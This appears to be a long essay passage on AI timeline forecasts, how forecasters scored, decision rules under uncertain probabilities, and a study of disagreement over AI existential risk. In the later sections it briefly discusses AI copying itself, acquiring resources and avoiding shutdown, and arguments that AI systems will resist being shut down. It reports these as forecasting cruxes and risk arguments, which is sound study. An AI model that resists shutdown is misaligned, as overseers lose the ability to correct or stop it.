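ChatGPT, which appeared between the two surveys, was important new evidence. But within the 2023 survey, the way Grace and colleagues framed the question changed the answer by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift between surveys. This suggests that respondents had no firm date in mind and that a moderate amount of news could change their estimates a lot, though framing doesn't explain the shift itself, because both surveys used the same mixture of formats.

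Sarma and his coauthors found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and they argue that agreement across independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods are only partly independent, because survey respondents, market traders and modelers all see the same new AI systems. If they all overreact to one, their forecasts will share the error.

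The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares LEAP's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, with its first, nine months earlier. In both, respondents predicted how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both surveys, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

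Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. After the same nine months of AI progress, about 15% of participants had raised their forecast and 11% had lowered it by more than one level. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

In the eighth survey, the median expert also gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. For someone who gave both median answers, the probability of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, though the median year is easy to misread as a 50% chance by then. The probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

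Some of the panel's forecasts looked out of date before the survey had closed. When it opened on April 20, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took human experts 1.5 hours, by METR's measurements. The median forecast among the panel's experts was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' median year for 8-hour tasks was 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, and so does going from 3.4 to 8. The medians therefore imply that AI would make as much progress in the last eight months of 2026 as in the following three years or more. The two medians may have come from different experts, and some experts may have expected progress to slow sharply. Others may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

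### How the forecasts have scored

The largest set of AI-related forecasts with known outcomes comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks and related trends (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a first assessment of the forecasts' accuracy on questions whose deadlines had passed.

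Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how well AI would do. The assessment covered three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. On average across the four, superforecasters had given AI a 9.7% chance of doing as well as it did, and experts had given it 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Across all resolved questions, including those not about AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.

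A similar surprise soon followed LEAP's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of these seven problems, and only one had been solved when LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

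Experts with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within about a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Those with low estimates pointed out that people had solved only one of them in 25 years, or doubted that AI could invent the new concepts a solution would need. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

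On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Hassabis's predicted date was therefore only a couple of months too early, though he had expected a different company to solve it.

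The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he said he had found "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step. The Lean community blog certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted every step.

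Other forecasters were surprised too. When 17 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), their median date was December 2035. This question was stricter than LEAP's, since it required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Scoring one early success

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The median expert's 10% for 2027 scores 0.81 (0.9²) if the proofs count and 0.01 (0.1²) if they don't count by then.

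Whether they count depends on the Clay Institute. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the question resolves as yes only if the institute credibly reports a solution by AI, or by people who say that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without it. The institute has called the Riemann proof historic, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that formal verification alone does not satisfy the institute's rules, which also require that mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

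The prize rules also require at least two years between publication and award. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and one of LEAP's authors, explained that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mostly because of Hassabis's statement. If LEAP waits until the prize's conditions are met, Mayland's 2% will score almost perfectly, although AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. If LEAP accepts an earlier report, the same 2% will score 0.96, close to the worst possible.

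Some experts probably gave low probabilities because they doubted AI's abilities, and others because they had read the rules. We can't tell these two groups apart from the score. A question that resolved when independent checkers confirmed a proof would have tested opinions about AI much better.

Even setting the rules aside, one result is weak evidence about calibration. It is no surprise when an event given a 60% chance happens. The 10% for 2027 is more informative. Suppose an observer sees two equally likely possibilities: the panel is calibrated on such questions, or events to which it gives 10% actually happen 40% of the time. One such event happening is four times as likely under the second possibility, so it raises the probability of that possibility from 50% to 80%.

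That calculation assumes that the observer chose the question before knowing the answer, but people are discussing this forecast because the result was spectacular. Early results are also biased, because a forecast about what will happen by 2040 can resolve early only if the event happens. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance of happening by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. At the end of 2027, about ten questions will have resolved, all as yes, and the panel will seem to have been too cautious every time. By 2040, about sixty of the hundred events will have happened, as the panel forecast. A fair assessment in 2027 has to count all hundred forecasts for 2027, including those for the ninety or so events that haven't happened.

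The tournament's misses in mathematics don't have this second problem, because those forecasts were for fixed dates. Together with the Millennium problems, they are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. But they are not independent evidence about forecasting in general, since a single mistake about how fast AI would improve could have produced all of them.

Correcting every AI forecast upward would therefore go too far. Mayland expected more than the panel did on the Millennium problems but much less on robotaxis. He thought they would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the experts' median was about 7%. He reasoned that regulators and manufacturing would hold the cars back even if the technology was ready. Mathematical proofs don't need regulatory approval, so the events of 2026 are little evidence for or against his robotaxi forecast.

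### From the next year to the next century

The assessment of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no clear relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. If the people who forecast the near future well had also agreed about the distant future, their opinions would deserve extra weight.

Nobody can therefore use the tournament to argue that the better forecasters have sided with either camp. Short-run accuracy may still be relevant, since the questions that had resolved covered only three years and many subjects other than AI, and participants may have differed too little in skill for a relationship to show up.

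Short-run results bear most directly on long-run forecasts that depend on the same process. Someone who expected AI to need decades to help prove the Riemann hypothesis should now expect earlier dates for other achievements in mathematics, and probably for AI that does research on AI. The connection with unemployment is weaker because unemployment also depends on what companies and customers do, and the connection with extinction is weaker still.

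LEAP's conditional forecasts show how much uncertainty may remain after evidence arrives. The experts' median probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. By the end of 2030, everyone will know roughly how fast progress was, so anyone who accepts those two figures will know which one applies. But a record of correct forecasts about benchmarks and proofs will not have tested whether the 10% should have been 1% or 50%.

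## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are in doubt

A government setting its budget this year has to act on the experts' 10% without waiting until 2100 to learn whether it was right. That probability rests mostly on ignorance, which changes the best choice for some decisions but not for others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can spend $10 billion now to prepare for rapid AI progress. Preparing would prevent the entire $100 billion loss that rapid progress would otherwise cause the country. The probability of rapid progress is somewhere between 5% and 25%.

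Without preparation, the expected loss is the probability times $100 billion. The break-even point is 10%, where the expected loss equals the $10 billion cost of preparing. At 14%, the average probability economists gave to rapid progress by 2030, the expected loss is $14 billion, so preparing is the better choice.

### When only the average counts

If the government must make a single decision now and wants the lowest expected loss, it needs only the average probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 55% chance that the right probability is 5% and a 45% chance that it is 25%. The average is 14%, and the expected loss without preparation is $14 billion, the same as if the probability were known to be 14%.

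Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, made this argument using failures at nuclear power plants. He added that the number to use is the mean of the possible probabilities, although people sometimes suggest the median. The difference would matter here, because the median economist gave rapid progress a 10% probability, exactly the break-even point. But Howard's argument is about one person's uncertainty, so it supports using the economists' average only if the government thinks each economist is equally likely to be right.

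The width of the range matters only if the break-even point lies inside it. If the evidence supported a range of 11–25%, preparing would be the better choice at every probability in that range, and disagreement among experts within it would not change the decision.

### What it is worth to find out

The reason the probability is 14% starts to matter once the government can learn more before committing the money. If it could find out for certain whether rapid progress is coming, it would spend the $10 billion only in the 14% of cases where it needs to, for an expected cost of $1.4 billion. Without that information, its best choice costs $10 billion, so perfect information is worth up to $8.6 billion.

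By the same calculation, the information is worth $4.5 billion if the probability is 5%, $9 billion if it is 10% and $7.5 billion if it is 25%. It is worth most at the break-even point, where the government is least sure what to do.

Research can't give the government a perfect forecast, but it might show whether the right probability is 5% or 25%. If it is 5%, the government won't prepare and its expected loss is $5 billion. If it is 25%, the government will prepare at a cost of $10 billion. These cases have probabilities of 55% and 45%, so the expected cost with research is $7.25 billion. That is $2.75 billion less than preparing now, so the research is worth up to that much. If the 14% came from a lottery with known odds, research could not change it and would be worth nothing. Two governments that both estimate 14% could therefore agree on whether to prepare today but disagree on whether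 to pay for a study.

All these values hold only if the government can still prepare after it learns the answer. If preparation takes five years and good evidence comes only two years ahead, the evidence is worth nothing for this decision.

### Rules for a range

The calculation with 55% and 45% assumed that the government could say how likely each probability was. A government with only an imprecise probability, the range of 5–25%, can't compute an average and needs a different rule. Two common rules use the ends of the range. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

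| Choice | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 25% | Largest expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Do not prepare | 5 | 25 | 25 | 15 |

The worst-case rule picks the choice with the smallest maximum expected loss. Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one available at each probability, and picks the choice whose largest gap is smallest. If the probability is 5%, the government's expected loss is $5 billion higher if it prepares than if it doesn't, and if the probability is 25%, it is $15 billion higher if it doesn't prepare. Both rules favor preparing here.

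The worst-case rule and minimax regret can disagree. If preparing cost $20 billion, the worst-case rule would still favor it, since $20 billion is less than $25 billion. But the largest regret would be $15 billion for preparing and $5 billion for not preparing, so minimax regret would reject it. In this two-way choice, the worst-case rule always leads to the same decision as assuming a probability of 25%, and minimax regret to the same decision as assuming 15%, the middle of the range. A government that adopts either rule is therefore implicitly choosing a probability, perhaps without noticing which one.

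### Ellsberg's urns

Many people seem to judge bets by something like the worst-case rule. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people to imagine two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each color, and the other an unknown mix. A correct bet on the color of the next ball pays $100. Most people did not care which color they bet on, but with either color, they preferred to draw from the urn with known odds.

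No set of probabilities fits these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red seems to think red is less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. If so, she should think black is more than 50% likely there and prefer the unknown urn for a bet on black.

Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, described earlier with blue in place of black, leads to the same difficulty. Thirty balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow." The only change in the second pair of bets is that yellow wins either way. According to statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle," a result that is the same for both bets should not affect which one a person prefers.

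The worst-case rule does fit these choices. A bet on red wins a third of the time, while a bet on black might never win. A bet on "black or yellow" wins two-thirds of the time, while a bet on "red or yellow" might win only a third of the time.

Ellsberg called what people were avoiding "ambiguity." Ambiguity depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is, and how far its sources agree. It is close to a lack of what Keynes called weight, but ambiguity can remain high even with plenty of evidence if that evidence conflicts, as it does on AI risk.

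Ellsberg relied on hypothetical questions and informal conversations, not a controlled experiment. Some of the economists he asked, such as Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's principles. Others, including Savage himself, broke them and wanted to keep their choices after thinking them over. Later experiments generally confirmed that people prefer known odds when they could win a prize. When people faced losses, some experiments found that most preferred the unknown odds, so the preference for known odds is a doubtful guide to how people want governments to handle catastrophes.

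### Is avoiding unknown odds a mistake?

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that Ellsberg's subjects were irrational to prefer bets with known probabilities. They accept a generous test of rationality, which a choice passes if the person doesn't regret it after someone explains what it involves. Ellsberg's subjects pass that test for a single bet, but the economists think the subjects would be embarrassed by what the same attitude leads to when information arrives in stages.

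The 90-ball urn illustrates the problem. Suppose a woman who follows the worst-case rule will bet on red or black, and a yellow ball wins for her either way. She values a bet on black, which wins if the ball is black or yellow, at $67. She values a bet on red, which wins if the ball is red or yellow, at $33, so she plans to bet on black.

Now someone offers to tell her, truthfully and for free, whether the ball is yellow before she bets. If it is, her choice of bet doesn't matter. If it isn't, the chance of red is between a third and 100%, and the chance of black is between zero and two-thirds, so the worst-case rule makes her switch to red. She knows in advance that hearing the answer would leave her with the bet she values at $33 instead of the one she values at $67, so she would pay up to $33 not to hear it.

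She can avoid this by sticking to her original plan, but then her choice can depend on a sunk cost, which economists teach students to ignore. Suppose yellow wins only if she has paid a fee beforehand. Her best plan is to bet on black if she has paid and on red if she hasn't. After she learns that the ball is not yellow, the fee can't affect what she wins, yet her choice of color still depends on whether she paid it.

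Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid unknown odds out of a habit that is useful elsewhere. If a stranger offers a bet on a draw from an urn he filled himself, refusing is sensible because he may have rigged it. The mistake is to apply the habit to an urn that nobody has rigged. By this argument, a government should be wary of an AI company's own estimate of its product's risks, but should not penalize a policy merely because the science is unsettled.

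Defenders of the Ellsberg choices have proposed other ways of updating on evidence, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that these make beliefs depend on more than the facts. They explicitly exclude minimax regret from their criticism, along with theories in which a person has no preference between some options, like the forecaster earlier who would neither buy nor sell a ticket at prices between $11 and $25. But their criticism is a strong objection to a government using the worst-case rule if it expects to keep learning, because the rule could give it a reason to cancel a useful study.

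A person who can choose her color can remove the disadvantage of the urn with unknown odds by tossing a coin to decide between red and black. She then has exactly a one-half chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. The government in the invented case can't protect itself this way, because it can't arrange to gain from rapid progress as easily as it could lose.

### Trying a policy in many futures

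Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND use a method they call robust decision making. They start with a policy and look for the conditions in which it fails, instead of settling on a probability and then looking for the best policy. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes in detail an early study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two. They built a simulation of how producers adopt new energy technology. Many of its inputs were uncertain, so they chose 1,611 combinations of values consistent with the data. For each combination, they measured how far each policy fell short of the best one.

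They then found the five inputs that mattered most and mapped the conditions that favored each policy. The combination of taxes and subsidies was the better choice if serious climate damage and certain market failures were both at least moderately probable. Finally, they searched the remaining combinations for cases that would overturn this conclusion. If they had found any, they could have changed the policies and repeated the analysis.

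The method can be tried on the invented case by adding a third policy. The government pays $2 billion to monitor AI progress and prepares only if its monitors raise an alarm. Suppose that they give a timely warning of rapid progress 80% of the time, and that 10% of the time when progress isn't rapid they raise a false alarm. At 14%, the expected cost is $6.8 billion:

2 + 0.14 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.86 × 0.1 × 10 = 6.78

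It is $4.4 billion at 5% and $9.8 billion at 25%, so monitoring beats both original policies across the whole range.

The next step is to look for futures in which this policy fails. Changing the false alarm rate does little harm, but the policy depends heavily on the rate of timely warnings. If that rate is 50% instead of 80%, monitoring is the best policy only when the probability of rapid progress is between about 6.5% and 13%. When that probability is 25%, monitoring has an expected cost of $16.5 billion, far more than preparing at once.

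Monitors might miss the signs because AI companies stop letting them test their newest models. The government could therefore amend the policy so that it also prepares if monitors lose that access. If they do, the policy would cost $12 billion whatever the probability of rapid progress. This improves on the original policy only if that probability is above about 17%, so the amendment is a kind of insurance that the government may or may not want. But the discussion has moved from when rapid progress will happen to whether monitors can test the models, which the government can influence.

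### Planning for AGI without a date

In their 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues apply similar thinking to AGI. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios to prepare for, instead of choosing the best policy for one predicted date. Defense planners already work this way. They prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because the war is plausible and would have enormous consequences.

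The report separates policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI models and forums for international coordination would be useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it comes soon, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it comes late. Officials who choose a policy that depends on timing should say which dates they are assuming and when they will reconsider.

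Different kinds of evidence should then prompt different policies.

| Policy area | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | AI demonstrates a dangerous ability in tests | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Nothing; support should be continuous | Stopping and restarting long projects is costly |
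| Help for workers | Job losses, wages and productivity change | Officials can measure these effects and respond in proportion |

The last row needs a qualification, because laws, budgets and retraining programs take years to set up, and a government that waits for mass layoffs before starting will be too late. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029 or earlier, in which case many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready.

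The report's observable triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is distant include the multiweek software projects mentioned earlier and AI that automates more than half of AI research. The research trigger would be hard to apply. METR estimated in November that research at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before, but the estimate does not measure what share of the work AI did, so two people could reasonably disagree about whether the trigger had been met.

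Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. They think a milestone's significance depends too much on circumstances nobody can foresee. But leaving the response entirely open makes it easy to explain away each milestone after it happens. A government could commit in advance to a smaller step, such as a public review within 60 days, and then decide what to do.

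A common argument for early preparation is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. The report partly supports this, since testing facilities and skilled staff remain useful even if AGI comes late. But it also describes how badly designed rules can favor large companies over new ones and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. In the invented case, if such side effects added $5 billion to the cost of preparing, the break-even probability would rise from 10% to 15%, just above the economists' average.

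Forecasts would also be more useful to officials if they were conditional on policy. A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular action would lower it. The invented case assumed that $10 billion would prevent the whole loss. For a real program, forecasters could estimate the probability of a large loss with and without the program. At a conference in June 2026, Ezra Karger, whose survey supplied the 14%, made the related suggestion that researchers start from questions policymakers care about rather than from the academic literature (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

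### Remote possibilities

Under a worst-case rule, a single extreme opinion can determine the policy. If the government widens its range from 5–25% to 5–60% because one more expert says 60%, the rule justifies spending up to $60 billion to prevent the $100 billion loss, even if every other expert says 25% or less. A cruder version of the rule ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes, so it justifies any spending below $100 billion, however unlikely the loss.

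Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules ignore moderate opinions, because only the most pessimistic probabilities in the set affect the choice. They also object to a rule that averages the most pessimistic and most optimistic opinions, because those in between still have no influence.

A defender can reply that the range should contain only probabilities that the evidence supports, so the 60% must be justified before it is included. This helps, but it leaves open which probabilities qualify, since people with serious arguments give both very high and very low probabilities of AI catastrophe. Robust decision making offers a better reply, since its users usually look for policies that do acceptably well over a wide range of futures instead of the policy with the best worst case.

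### Hidden probabilities

Another difficulty with judging a policy by how wide a range of futures it can handle is that the width depends on the scale. Preparing is better than not preparing for every probability from 10% to 25%, which is three-quarters of the range from 5% to 25%. On a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, so that 5% to 10% counts as much as 10% to 20%, the share is only 57%. Treating three-quarters as the right figure assumes that every percentage point is equally likely, which is a probability distribution of the kind the method was supposed to do without.

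Mogensen and Thorstad trace this problem to one of the rules that inspired the method, which explicitly gives equal weight to every possible set of probabilities. They think the worry may be answerable, and compare choosing a robust policy with approval voting, in which each voter may approve of several candidates. An election gives every voter an equal say without assuming that each is equally likely to be right. The comparison works less well for futures, because somebody has to decide which futures to count and how many similar ones to include.

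That decision can change the results. Quinn and colleagues, in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020), studied hundreds of users who compete for water in the Colorado River basin. They drew one set of futures from recent history, one from climate projections, one from reconstructions of the distant past, and one from a wide range covering all three. The four sets led to different conclusions about which users were most robust and which uncertainties mattered most. The supposedly neutral sets also assumed that uncertain factors varied independently, the same assumption that distorted the productivity simulation described earlier.

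McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, reached a more reassuring result on a standard test problem about managing a lake. The choice of scenarios greatly changed each option's robustness score but had little effect on the ranking, so a manager would have made a similar decision with any of the sets of scenarios. Two studies, one of a lake and one of a river, are too few to show which result is more typical. An analyst of AI policy could check whether the ranking of policies depends on the scenarios by repeating the analysis with scenarios from people who expect slow progress and from people who expect rapid progress.

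Mogensen and Thorstad add that the case for robust decision making depends on arguments for the method rather than a record of long-run success. The method is only a few decades old, and the decisions it is meant for take longer than that to play out.

The method still uses probabilities. According to a commentary on the Colorado study, DMDU Society's *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), analysts treat futures as equally likely at first and judge their likelihood later, with the people the decision affects. By then they know which probabilities the decision depends on. In the invented case, the analysts would tell ministers that preparing at once has a lower expected loss than doing nothing if the probability of rapid progress is above 10%. A minister who still wanted to do nothing would have to argue that the probability is lower, or that the $10 billion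 would not prevent the loss.

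## What explicit uncertainty does for debate

Forecasters who say which of their claims are guesses and what evidence would change their minds should be able to identify the step in dispute and agree on an observation that would settle it. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with two groups whose estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of 250. The participants learned a good deal about why they disagreed but hardly changed their estimates.

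### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The 22 participants estimated the probability that AI causes an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This included human extinction and also a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The project produced the estimates of 0.001 and 0.25 that Lohn discusses.

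The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. The institute chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how common either view is.

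*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier tournament offered incentives for sharing good arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Critics suspected that the participants hadn't engaged enough, or that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for concern. This time the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which each summarized the other's position. The skeptics could also question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency.

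| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

Even this small movement was only partly due to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, some raised their estimates and others lowered them.

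Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main explanation. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. Both groups knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long theoretical arguments, and that the concerned participants thought AI was progressing quickly and would be hard to control. Still, people can summarize an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The groups may also have used probabilities to mean different things, as Lohn suggests, which could explain part of the gap.

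### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main point in dispute. The researchers turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated the risk if the answer was no.

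In an ideal case, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree about the risk only because the first gives explosive growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%, so they would agree almost completely by 2030, when they would know whether it had happened.

The best real question was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The researchers paired every skeptic with every concerned participant and compared all 121 pairs. They call the skeptic in the median pair Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

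| Participant | Probability of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes to the question would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22% probability of yes, so the expected gap is 21.7 points, only one point smaller than today's. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, resolving the question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

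Even that reduction depends on whose probability of yes is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because her possible new estimates must average to her current one and Blake's hardly move. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap is 20.9 points. In general, two people who agree on how likely a crux is should expect its answer to leave them at least as far apart in percentage points as before, though both may learn something from it. Someone looking for a question that will bring two people together should therefore start with events to which they give very different probabilities.

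The median skeptic gave the METR question a 1% chance of resolving yes, but would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it did. Skeptics could hardly have expected much larger revisions. Someone who starts at 0.1% and revises consistently can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% averages to 0.1% even if the estimate falls to zero otherwise.

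Learning the answers to some questions would push people further apart. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, will say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk has halved. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would lower that to 15% if they did or raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, put the risk at one in a billion and would not change her estimate either way. Both thought the answer would probably be no, so they should expect to disagree more by 2030. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would have ignored the result.

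Yet for the concerned group, this was the most informative of the questions that resolve by 2030. For the skeptics, it was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster will put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. This may be reasonable, because trusted colleagues would probably change their minds only if they had learned something new. But if both sides wait for their own experts to change their minds, the debate could go on for a long time.

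Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk on learning that American growth averaged at least 4% from 2023 to 2030, or that the government required tests of AI systems before their release. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median estimate would have been 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics, close to their existing estimates. So the proofs of 2026 would probably have done little to narrow the disagreement between the groups.

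People can also agree that an event matters and disagree about what it would mean. The researchers asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

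These results come from a small sample, and participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. Nobody asked them how they would respond to several surprises at once. The questions also covered less than a tenth of the time until 2100. Better cruxes may exist, but 22 motivated people spent eight weeks looking for them.

### What the groups agreed about

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes, and the answers made the groups look much less opposed. Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. They also estimated when AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being.

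| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. Before 2100, the groups differ by a factor of less than five, compared with about 170 in their final forecasts of existential catastrophe. Over a thousand years, they nearly agree. The skeptics expected many of the same harms but thought they would come later and be less likely to kill everyone. Their median year for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

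The forecasts of 0.12% and 20% alone would not have revealed this. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%. But forecasts for the year 3023 rest on almost no evidence, so the similar totals may show that both groups knew equally little.

The remaining disagreement was partly about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, such as the argument that AI systems with almost any goal will seek resources and resist being shut down. The skeptics wanted to see AI do these things. Labels would make this disagreement easy to see, since both groups could label a step "derived from theory" and still disagree about how much weight it deserves. More facts about AI would not directly settle that, although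 a record of how often such arguments have succeeded in other fields might help.

### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates like these. They start from the political principle that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it disadvantages everyone who would have used them, and it can't justify that to them just by saying that forecasters put the risk at 10%.

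Narayanan and Kapoor then ask where a justified probability could come from. Car insurers can use past frequencies, and their estimates might change by only about 20% with a different comparison group. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. They argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

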